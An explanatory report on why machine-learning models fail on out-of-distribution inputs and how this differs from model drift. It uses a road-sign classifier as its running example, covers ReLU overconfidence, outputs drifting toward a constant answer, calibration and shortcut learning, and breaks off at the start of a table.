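# Why AI systems fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how this differs from model drift

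## What do "out-of-distribution" and "model drift" mean?

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning, in which engineers collect examples and run a program that adjusts a model until its outputs match the answers in those examples, rather than writing the rules by hand. A model built this way can fail after release for two reasons that people often confuse. The first is that an input can be out-of-distribution, which roughly means unlike anything likely to appear among the training examples. The model may get such an input wrong even on its first day in service. The second is model drift, in which the model works well at first but gets worse over months or years because the world has changed since it was trained.

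Both terms are defined using the word "distribution", and researchers disagree about exactly what each term means. Most of what follows uses one example, a model that reads road signs for a car. Its input, x, is a camera image. Its output, y, is the instruction the driver has to obey, such as "stop" or "no more than 50 km/h".

### The promise behind a test score

Suppose the engineers send cars around Germany for a year, photograph signs, and pay people to write down the right answer for each picture. A distribution, written P(x, y), describes what such a collection would yield if it went on forever: how probable each pairing of image and correct answer is. Nobody ever holds P itself. The engineers hold a finite sample from it, and they pick a model f whose average error on that sample is low. This average is the empirical risk,

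R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of examples and the loss L is zero for a right answer and larger for a worse one. What the engineers actually care about is the true risk, the expected loss over everything P could produce. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the standard reason for letting one stand in for the other: with enough examples, the empirical risk converges to the true risk. To check, engineers hold some examples back from training and score the model on those.

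The argument has a condition in it, which is that the examples in use come from the same P. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-world assumption. It is easy to forget, because the test score looks the same whether or not the assumption holds. Write Q for the distribution the car meets on the road, and R_P and R_Q for the expected loss under each. Then, trivially,

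R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)].

The test score estimates R_P but gives no information about the bracketed difference, even if the test set drawn from P is ten times larger. The difference can be negative, since Q might be easier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, treats this difference as an extra term added to the ordinary error from having too few examples, and says theory can only state the assumptions that keep it small. Time is one common source of the difference. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) points out that a model can score well on held-out data from its own period but fail on later data.

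### Ways for the distribution to change

Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. To say what kind, split the distribution in two:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x).

P(x) describes how often each kind of image appears. P(y|x) describes how likely each answer is to be right for a given image. "Stop" has nearly all the probability for a clean photograph of a stop sign, but if the sign is covered in snow, the probability is spread over several answers.

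In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The images are darker, but stop signs still mean stop. Covariate shift also occurs when a camera blurs, when there is more fog than the designers planned for, or when the training data has gaps because collecting it was too dangerous or expensive.

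In label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(y), changes while the appearance of each sign, P(x|y), stays the same. This is mostly harmless for clean images, but it can cause errors on ambiguous ones. Suppose a speed-limit sign is so smudged that it could equally be a 30 or an 80. If 30 signs were nine times as common as 80 signs in the training data, "30" is the right answer for such a smudge nine times in ten. On main roads, where 80 signs are nine times as common as 30 signs, "30" is right one time in ten. P(y|x) has therefore changed for that image, even though each sign still means the same thing.

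Semantic shift introduces classes that the model was not trained to recognize. For example, a city might put up a sign for a kind of traffic zone that didn't exist when engineers listed the model's possible answers. Any answer the model can give for that sign is wrong, so, as Yang and colleagues note, it should make no prediction.

In concept drift, the correct output for the same input changes over time. In many European countries, the sign bearing a town's name also sets the speed limit inside the town. If parliament lowers that limit from 50 to 40 km/h, a model that outputs 50 when shown a photograph of the sign is now wrong, even though the sign looks the same. Whether this counts as concept drift depends on what the model predicts, because a model that outputs only "town sign" and leaves other software to look up the limit is still correct.

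Naming a type of shift assumes that some part of the distribution has stayed the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* identifies the most common mistake as naming a shift without checking that this part is stable. When the sign reader moves from Calais to Dover, the scenery and weather change, but so does the meaning of the signs. A red ring around "50" means 50 km/h in France and 50 miles per hour in Britain. P(y|x) has changed between places rather than over time, and a remedy for covariate shift, which takes P(y|x) as fixed, would leave the car driving at the wrong speed.

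Other papers use these terms differently. Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both new classes and changed meanings, since both alter P(y|x). Hodge and colleagues also use "semantic shift" as an umbrella term, but within it they call the arrival of a new class "label shift", a term Holzinger and Colletti use for a change in how common the existing classes are. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses "semantic shift" for a change in some hidden factor, such as an instruction, that may not show in the inputs. Using one term for new classes and changed meanings obscures a practical difference, because a model should abstain when it meets an unknown sign but give a different answer when it meets a redefined one.

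### Rare signs, foreign signs and winter traffic

People say "the model had never seen anything like it" about at least three different situations.

A rare input can still be in-distribution. If a sign appears in only a handful of training images, the model may fail to learn it. The sign is an edge case because the training distribution does produce it, and more examples would probably help. Hodge and colleagues, who give this example, instead count the sign as out-of-distribution relative to the model, because the training data include too few examples to cover it properly. They also describe a sign that a model misses because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. This is an ordinary learning failure and has little to do with unfamiliarity.

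Their other example is a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car built for the European market. The sign lies entirely outside the training distribution and also outside the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the car is supposed to work. An input can also lie outside the training distribution but inside the operating domain. For example, a sign might stand only on a few Alpine passes where the data-collection cars never drove. This case is more worrying than the Chinese sign because the manufacturer has approved the car for those roads, but no training or test images cover them.

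A population of inputs can also change without any single input being unusual. Suppose 2% of the training images for a car's model show night scenes, and the model is right 99% of the time by day and 80% of the time at night. Its test score is 98.6%. If the car is sold in northern Norway, where perhaps 60% of the images in December are dark, accuracy falls to 87.6%. The training set contained plenty of images like each of these, and only the mixture is new. A more extreme example uses numbers as inputs. The training data follow a bell curve centred on zero, and one day all the new inputs fall very close to zero. Each new input is nearer the peak than most of the training data, so nobody could tell that the population had changed by looking at one input at a time.

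The reverse also happens. One Chinese sign among a million German ones is wholly unfamiliar and leaves the overall distribution about where it was.

### Where "out-of-distribution" begins

Nobody knows P for camera images, so we can't classify an input as out-of-distribution by checking whether its probability falls below a threshold. Any threshold would be arbitrary anyway. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that no absolute boundary can exist in advance, because drawing it would already require a perfect detector. So researchers choose a boundary for each study, and their choices differ. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, think this is dangerous because people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

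Under the broadest definition, used by Tamang and colleagues, test data are out-of-distribution whenever their joint distribution of inputs and answers differs at all from the one in training. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses much the same definition for programs that learn by trial and reward. It acknowledges that the label alone does not show what changed, which could be the starting conditions, the sensors, the way the environment responds to actions, or the reward. This definition excludes almost nothing, since even two batches of road images from consecutive weeks will differ somewhere. It also describes whole datasets, so it can't settle whether a single image is out-of-distribution.

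According to Yang and colleagues, most work on detecting such inputs uses a much narrower definition that counts only unknown classes. Under that definition, a stop sign under snow is in-distribution, and the Chinese sign is out-of-distribution if its meaning is missing from the model's list. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work, so they wrote one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. In their version, a new distribution is out-of-distribution relative to a reference distribution if, for every share δ below 100%, some region holds more than δ of the new distribution's probability and none of the reference distribution's. Loosely, practically all of the new data must fall where reference data never does. Car photographs meet this condition relative to a dataset of animals, but the Norwegian winter doesn't meet it relative to the training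 data, which already included darkness.

Zhang and colleagues also say that a blurry photograph of a dog remains in-distribution because "dog" is a known class, which fits the formula less neatly. Their definition concerns pairs of image and label. If every training photograph is sharp, the pair of a blurry image and the label "dog" has probability zero, so a strict reading puts it out-of-distribution. It stays in-distribution only if the reference distribution means something like dogs in general, and then human judgement, rather than the formula, decides what belongs together.

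There is still a decent argument for the narrow definition. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) objects to benchmarks that treat altered images of known classes as out-of-distribution, because a model is supposed to generalise beyond its training data. For example, a sign reader that rejected every snowy stop sign would be useless in snowy weather.

The argument weakens as wrong answers become more harmful. Yang and colleagues accept that in tasks such as classifying medical images, the people in charge may want a model to answer only for inputs just like its training data and reject all others. Anthony and colleagues take a similar approach. They trained classifiers to sort skin lesions into malignant and benign using pictures without ink marks, then counted pictures with ink on the skin as out-of-distribution. An inked mole is therefore treated as out-of-distribution while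 a blurred dog is treated as in-distribution, although in both cases the class is familiar and only the image has changed.

Yang and colleagues offer a definition that covers both: an out-of-distribution input is one to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The model's builders decide which inputs it should generalize to, and they can write this down. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) does so for a system that uses an aircraft camera to estimate the plane's position relative to a runway. The system has to work within 10 metres to either side and 15 degrees of rotation, and it has to reject any image from outside that range. For unfamiliar runways or odd lighting, it may either find the right position or reject the image. The paper also describes a case that no list of classes can settle. If the training images show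 stop signs by day and night but give-way signs only by day, it is unclear whether a give-way sign at night is out-of-distribution, even if the model handles it well.

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) reports that some studies count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, some count them all as out-of-distribution, and others sort them by criteria that include whether the model predicts them correctly. Sorting by correct prediction reflects what users care about, but it moves the boundary every time someone retrains the model. It also means that "out-of-distribution" can't explain why the model gets an input wrong, because getting it wrong is part of the definition.

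For that reason, the term here refers to the training distribution alone. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would produce it with zero or negligible probability. This includes inputs from unknown classes, and also the night photograph if every training image shows daylight. "Negligible" is imprecise, so some inputs, such as the give-way sign at night, are borderline. Two separate terms describe what a system should do with OOD inputs. OOD generalisation means answering them correctly anyway, and OOD detection means deciding whether a single input comes from outside the training distribution.

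### What drifts in "model drift"

"Shift" covers any difference between training and use, including a difference between two places at the same time, while "drift" nearly always implies change over time. "Data drift" usually means that the input distribution, P(x), changes over time; Holzinger and Colletti call this covariate drift or virtual drift. Some people use "model drift" to mean falling accuracy and others use it to mean concept drift, so it can refer to a symptom or one of its possible causes.

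In this report, model drift refers to a symptom, the decline over time in the performance of a deployed model that nobody has changed. It is also called temporal degradation, which is arguably a better name because the model itself hasn't changed. If a company ships an update that reads signs worse than the old version did, that is a bad update rather than model drift.

Distinguishing symptom from cause matters because either can occur alone. As car designs change, the traffic behind the signs looks different from year to year, but the sign reader keeps working, which is data drift without model drift. After the new town speed limit, the images are statistically the same as before, but every answer to a town sign is wrong. Real cases tend to combine a change in the inputs with a change in the correct answers. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from past usage,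 temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. Both parts of the distribution plausibly change in this case, P(x) because hot days become more frequent, and P(y|x) because households with solar panels draw less from the grid on a hot day than they used to.

Out-of-distribution failures and model drift differ in whether people had good reason to trust the model beforehand. An out-of-distribution input resembles no training example and falls outside every test, so nobody had reason to expect a correct answer, and the model can fail on such an input in the first minute of use. With model drift, engineers tested the model on the conditions it then faced and got an accurate score, so people had good reason to trust it. Then the conditions changed, and the score no longer applied. The two may not stay separate in practice, since a changing world also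 produces inputs that no test covered.

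## What does a model do with an input unlike anything it was trained on?

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) give experimental evidence against what they call the prevailing belief in machine learning, that models fail unpredictably and with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. However, a theorem supports the part about high confidence. How a classifier computes its confidence helps explain why the theorem and the experiments can point in opposite directions.

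### How a classifier arrives at 95%

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers. If the sign reader's list has forty instructions, the network computes a score for each one and outputs the instruction with the highest score. It does this for every image, including a Chinese sign, so it always outputs one of the forty instructions unless engineers have added an option such as "none of these".

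A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that class k, with score f_k, gets

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)),

where K is the number of classes. The largest of these probabilities is what people usually mean by the model's confidence. With two classes the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, because only the gaps matter. Confidence therefore measures how far one known answer is ahead of the other known answers. It doesn't measure how closely the image resembles the training data, and "stop" can come out at 95% when all forty instructions fit badly.

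The probability p_k is still useful on familiar inputs. Training penalises the network for giving the right answer a low probability, and this pushes p_k towards the true probability of class k for that kind of image. But the penalty applies only to the training examples, and on any other input the scores are whatever the weights learned from those examples produce.

### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

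Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for one large family of networks, the network's confidence in some class tends to 100% as you keep scaling up almost any input.

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple function. In a ReLU network, that function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. When the pattern of on and off units is fixed, only multiplication and addition remain, and the whole network, however deep, reduces to one formula, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a table of weights and a is a list of constants. A different pattern gives a different V and a, so the space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of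 flat-sided regions, each with its own formula. This makes the network a piecewise affine function. It remains one with convolutional layers, pooling and skip connections, which are all common in image models.

If we multiply every number in an input x by a growing factor α, the input moves along a straight ray away from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it, so once the input leaves a region, it can never return. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

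In that last region, the score of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the row of V belonging to class k and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is the weighted sum of the input's numbers using that row. The gap between classes k and l is

α⟨v_k − v_l, x⟩ + (a_k − a_l).

The second part is constant and the first grows in proportion to α, so the gap between the leading class's score and every other score grows without limit. As the gap grows, the softmax confidence in the leading class approaches 1.

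Suppose two classes have scores 0.8α and 0.3α. At α = 1 the gap is 0.5 and the confidence is 62%. At α = 10 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, and at α = 20 the confidence is above 99.99%. The larger input has the same pattern in bigger numbers, so it contains no new evidence for the winning class.

The theorem leaves out a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie exactly. It also requires that the rows of V for any two classes differ. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this requirement unless its output is constant anyway.

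Some obvious fixes don't work. Engineers often soften a classifier's confidence by dividing all scores by a number called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, confidence in the example above still approaches 1, but it reaches 99.3% at α = 100 instead of α = 10. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because the answers to far-away inputs have very high confidence. An ordinary extra class for "none of these" adds a row to V, but that class scores highest in only some directions. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, tested the theorem by moving random inputs a distance set by a factor of 10,000. They trained standard networks on five image datasets and set a confidence cut-off that 95% of familiar images would pass. At least 99.4% of the far-away inputs also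 passed.

A radial basis function (RBF) network, by contrast, becomes uncertain far from its training data. Each score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples, and each bump fades with distance as e^(−γd²), where d is the distance and γ sets how quickly it fades. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, and so are the scores. Softmax then gives every class nearly the same probability, which for forty road signs is about 2.5%. Certainty far from the data therefore comes from the ReLU design and is not an inevitable result of learning from examples.

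### How far away can a photograph be?

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't directly apply to images. Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, and multiplying a photograph by ten pushes most of its values past the brightest white the file format can hold. The theorem applies more naturally to quantities without a ceiling, such as sums of money.

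They tested how much this matters with classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), house numbers (SVHN), and small photographs sorted into 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They took images of random noise and scaled each one up until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for the digit classifier and between 8 and 28 for the others. Scaling pushed pixel values in most of the images outside the valid range, so the researchers forced those values back into it. At least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%. This shows that classifiers can be far too confident about valid images, although the researchers constructed these ones deliberately.

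The same paper also reports the average confidence on images that nobody had tuned for the purpose:

| Classifier trained on | Its own test images | Images from another collection | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 65.4% (clothing) | 46.3% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 73.2% (CIFAR-10 photographs) | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 80.0% (house numbers) | 82.5% |
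| CIFAR-100 photographs | 75.1% | 57.0% (house numbers) | 61.4% |

These results give some support to both sides of the argument. In every row, the classifiers are less confident on strange images than on real data. But a classifier with ten classes and no relevant evidence should be about 10% confident, and confidence on strange images in the first three rows ranges from 46% to 82%. When the researchers adjusted the noise images to raise confidence, the average reached 100% for all four classifiers.

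### The pull towards a constant answer

Kang and colleagues concentrate on the drop in confidence, and argue that it is part of a wider pattern. Suppose a model had to give one fixed answer to every training example without seeing the input. The fixed answer with the lowest average loss is the optimal constant solution (OCS):

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where N is the number of training examples. What this answer looks like depends on the loss. For a classifier trained in the usual way, with a loss called cross-entropy, it is the list of class frequencies, so if 12% of the training signs were stop signs, "stop" gets 12%. For a model that predicts a number and pays for its squared error, it is the average of the training answers. A third kind of model predicts a number together with a margin of uncertainty, using a loss called Gaussian negative log-likelihood. Its best constant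 answer is the overall average with a very wide margin.

They hypothesize that outputs move towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data. They trained networks on eight datasets using these three losses and tested them on nine shifts. The image shifts included corrupted photographs, sketches and artistic renderings of familiar objects, new subtypes of known classes, blurred faces, and skin images from patients in other countries. The text shift used Amazon reviews by users who didn't appear in the training data.

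The researchers scored how strange each test set was by training a separate, simple classifier to tell the test items from the training items. A score of 0.5 meant this classifier couldn't separate them, and a score of 1 meant it separated them perfectly. They then measured the average distance between the main network's outputs and the OCS. The distance fell as strangeness rose, fairly consistently across the three losses, for images and text, and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

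In the models that predict a margin of uncertainty, the margin grew as the researchers rotated digits or added noise. A pull towards the best constant can explain this increase. It can't be explained by strange inputs merely making all of a network's outputs smaller, although that would also look like lower confidence in a classifier.

The researchers acknowledge that a change in the mixture alone, as in the Norwegian winter, can raise the strangeness score, because the score measures how easily two collections can be separated. The test on Amazon reviews probably exaggerates the trend, because the researchers kept only the reviews that the model had misclassified in order to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident about inputs they get wrong, even ordinary ones.

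### Shrinking signals and leftover biases

Why would a network fall back on this particular constant? Kang and colleagues propose an explanation with two parts, and they measured both.

First, the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens as it passes through the network. A trained network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, which each layer multiplies by its weights. Training makes the weights respond strongly to the few combinations of features that familiar images produce. An unfamiliar image produces other combinations, which overlap less with the weights, so the product is smaller, and the loss accumulates from layer to layer. In networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the signal in the later layers shrank steadily as the digits were rotated further or the photographs became noisier. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled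 photographs, showed the same trend on sketches and renderings.

The second part concerns the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. If the signal fades to nothing, only the biases determine the output. The researchers calculated what their networks would output if the features at a late layer were all zero, and the result closely matched the OCS.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70% of the training signs are stop signs and 30% are give-way signs, and that the model's biases alone reproduce those frequencies. The bias for "stop" must then be about 0.85 higher than the bias for "give way". For a clear give-way sign, the features add 5 to the "give way" score, so the model outputs "give way" with about 98% confidence. If a strange sticker reduces the features' contribution to a tenth, "give way" drops to 41% and the answer changes to "stop". With no signal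 left, the model outputs "stop" with 70% confidence for every image. The lower confidence is desirable, but the answer is simply the most common sign in the training data.

It is less clear why the biases would hold the best constant. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that networks learn the average of the training answers early in training, and that the bias terms drive this. The constant may therefore be in place before the network has learned much about the inputs. In a simplified setting, Kang and colleagues also proved that the final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. This bias matches the best constant if those examples have the same mix of classes as the rest, which need not be true.

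Later measurements show that unfamiliar inputs don't always have small features. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared the size of the final features across a range of ImageNet classifiers. Natural photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes tended to have larger features than familiar images, while artificial images with little variation, such as a single flat colour, often had small ones. This doesn't refute the proposed mechanism, since large features can still produce a small signal if they line up badly with the weights.

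### Making the default a cautious one

If a model's outputs move towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, engineers can try to choose a loss that makes that constant a safe output. Kang and colleagues tried this with a system that could either name the class of an image or abstain. The reward was +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

They trained one network to predict the reward for each option and took the option with the highest prediction. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. An ordinary classifier's best constant prediction is the list of class frequencies, which does not favour abstaining because abstaining is never the right answer in its training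 data.

The two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images in four datasets. As the images became stranger, the reward predictor abstained more often and increasingly outperformed the ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. The reward predictor did this although its training included no strange images. The classifier is a rather weak baseline, because under these rewards naming a class is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%, and a simple rule could have made the classifier abstain below 80% confidence. The researchers also tested an idealised system with a confidence threshold adjusted using the strange images themselves, and it did better than the reward predictor. They don't present their method as the best available.

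The caution comes entirely from the rewards. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.05, always naming the same class would earn an average of 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.055, which is more than abstaining earns. The same tendency towards a constant output would then make the system guess on unfamiliar inputs.

Something similar happens in language models. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B further training on multiple-choice questions, scoring right answers +2 and wrong answers −3. When abstaining also scored −3, the model increasingly guessed at random as questions became less familiar. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. The difference is that the default answer depended on the extra training examples about things the model didn't already know, not on the average of all the extra examples.

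### Inputs that break the pattern

Kang and colleagues found two clear exceptions to their hypothesis. One was adversarial inputs, which are images that someone has altered slightly, using the network's weights as a guide, to cause a mistake. A digit classifier's outputs were further from the constant on these images than on normal digits, and the internal signal was stronger. This makes sense if the alteration lines the features up with the weights, which is the opposite of what happens when an image is strange by accident.

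The other exception occurred without an attacker, in a model that estimated people's ages from photographs. When the researchers blurred the faces, the model's outputs moved towards the constant. When they added impulse noise, which scatters specks over the picture, the outputs moved away from the constant and the age estimates rose. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the specks made the photographs unusual, but the model still used them as strong evidence of age. A sign reader could have the same weakness. A foreign sign with a thick red ring may strongly trigger whatever the model learned about red rings, in which case the output would not move towards a default.

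### When the output is a number

Softmax keeps a classifier's outputs between 0 and 1, but a model that forecasts demand or estimates a distance often has no such limits. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3, and all of them fitted well in that range. Outside it, a ReLU network continues in a straight line with the slope it had at the edge. Above 3, that line is roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A sigmoid network, whose units have an upper limit on their outputs, levelled off at around 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network using GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU common in transformers, gave about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000.

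A ReLU network's straight-line extrapolation is sometimes correct. For example, a network trained on the function |x|, which consists of two straight lines, can continue it correctly to any distance, as long as the training range includes the corner. A model extrapolates well only if the true relationship has the shape that the network continues by default, and the training data can't show whether it does.

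Many modern networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network separately for each input, so a huge input no longer produces huge features. Rashid and colleagues point out that the theorem about certainty far from the data does not apply to these networks. Batch normalisation, an older technique, does not prevent huge features, because it rescales using statistics from the training data. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output bounded for every input, at least in the idealised case of infinitely wide networks.

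In practice, layer normalisation helped ordinary small networks predict a structural property of proteins when they were trained only on proteins with a small surface area and tested on larger ones. Networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation among the large proteins, and those without it explained 31%, although the two kinds did almost equally well on small proteins.

A bounded output can still be wrong, and a bounded score gap can still produce high confidence, since a gap of 5 is enough for 99.3%. Rocha and colleagues argue that settling on a constant is in some respects the more dangerous failure. Somebody will notice an electricity forecast of ten times the national capacity, but a forecast equal to last year's average may go unnoticed on a day of exceptional demand.

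### Both findings in one formula

The theorem and the experiments are compatible. Rocha and colleagues reconcile runaway outputs with constant ones by limiting runaway outputs to models that predict unbounded numbers. As they note, softmax outputs can't diverge. But this doesn't fully settle the matter for classifiers, because a softmax output can still approach 100%, as the theorem describes.

The formula for the score gap, α⟨v_k − v_l, x⟩ + (a_k − a_l), makes the difference clearer. In the theorem, the pattern of the input stays the same and its scale α grows, so the first term swamps the second. In most of the experiments, the pixel values stay within their normal range and the pattern changes. It matches the weights less well, the first term shrinks, and the constants are left. In the earlier example the gap was 0.5α. If a strange image reduces it to 0.05α, confidence at normal scale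 falls from 62% to 51%. Multiply that same image by 100, and confidence is 99.3%. (This is only a sketch, since a changed image usually also lands in a different region with its own V and a.)

The theorem describes a limit, and the scale at which confidence becomes extreme varies from network to network. The experiments report averages over whole test sets, which can hide variation between images. An average confidence of 80% on house numbers could mean that every image got 80%, or that half got 60% and half got 100%. In the test by Hein and colleagues, the individual values overlapped heavily with those for familiar images: a confidence cut-off that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. So "unpredictably" fairly describes how a model will respond to a single unfamiliar image, though it is too strong for the average response to a natural shift.

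### Do newer models behave the same way?

Recent studies test parts of this picture, though often on models that are several years old. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three newer designs from 2021 and 2022. It measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right.

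The newer designs were underconfident on familiar ImageNet photographs, although people had come to expect overconfidence. ConvNeXt's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points. On new photographs collected to resemble ImageNet, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 2 to 4 points for the newer designs and grew by 2 to 5 points for the older ones.

Distribution shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in all of the designs, including the newer ones, though less in those. The newer designs started out underconfident, so the rise brought them closer to the right level. Correcting the underconfidence removes this benefit. Adjusting the temperature on familiar images cut ConvNeXt's mismatch between confidence and accuracy on such images from 9.4 points to 1.6. For EVA, the same kind of correction made the mismatch on the most heavily corrupted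 images 3.4 points worse than leaving the model alone. The pattern also did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of their generation.

These findings are consistent with the tendency towards a constant output, because a model can become less confident and still grow more overconfident if its accuracy falls further than its confidence. For example, if confidence falls from 95% to 70% while accuracy falls from 95% to 40%, the model becomes overconfident by 30 percentage points.

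The training method matters as well as the design. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks of one design and four transformers, all trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and found that models that were more accurate on familiar images weren't always better at separating them from strange ones. Nobody seems to have repeated the scaling test or the full set of experiments on constant answers with the largest general-purpose models of 2026.

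However, a new theoretical result covers tabular foundation models, a recent kind of model that works on tables of data. These models receive a set of labelled examples together with the new case and predict its label without retraining. They compare the new case with the examples and give more weight to the similar ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) considers cases so remote that no example is noticeably more similar than any other. The model then takes a plain average of all the examples, with equal weights, so it makes the same prediction for every remote case. Its accuracy on such cases is the share of them for which that prediction is right.

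## Do good test scores predict behaviour on unfamiliar data?

Testing a model on randomly held-out examples is a reasonable way to measure its performance on more data of the same kind, but performance on other data is much harder to measure, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). An ordinary test score could still be a useful guide if models that do well on familiar data also tend to do well on unfamiliar data. They often do, and sometimes the relationship is remarkably regular, but there are exceptions, and you can't identify them from the test score.

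### Situations too rare to appear in the test

Suppose one road image in 100,000 shows a stop sign that a lorry has knocked flat. The chance that a random test set of 10,000 images contains no such sign is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90.

So there is a 90% chance that the test contains no flattened signs and gives no information about them. If one appears and the model gets it wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. A thousand cars that each read a thousand signs a day would together encounter about ten flattened signs daily. The engineers would need about 300,000 random images for a 95% chance of including at least one.

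A large enough test set will eventually include a flattened sign, but it will practically never include an out-of-distribution input, however large it is.

Engineers can instead search for rare cases and add them, but a handful of examples can be misleading. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ways to correct image classifiers when most of the minority groups had only two validation images each. The validation scores substantially overstated how well the corrected models did on the final test. For example, if twenty candidate models all guess at random between two classes, about five will get both images right by chance, and an engineer who picks the best scorer will pick one of those five.

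### A network that recognised the hospital

A test can also fail to predict behaviour on unfamiliar data because the test data contain the same misleading clue as the training data. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the collected data but not elsewhere. The shortcut also works on the held-out examples, so it raises the test score.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from NIH and Mount Sinai to detect pneumonia, holding back 20% of the patients there for testing. They also tested it on the Indiana images, which were not used in training. They scored the network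 by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training sites and 0.815 in Indiana. However, the same network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when the researchers evaluated each training site separately. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied about nine in ten of the pneumonia images but only two in ten of the rest. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any medical information.

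A network can easily learn to identify an image's source. The researchers trained another network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

The Indiana result was no worse than the result within either training site, so these figures alone don't show that the shortcut worsened results outside those sites. To test whether it could, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each training site. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the two sites.

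| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
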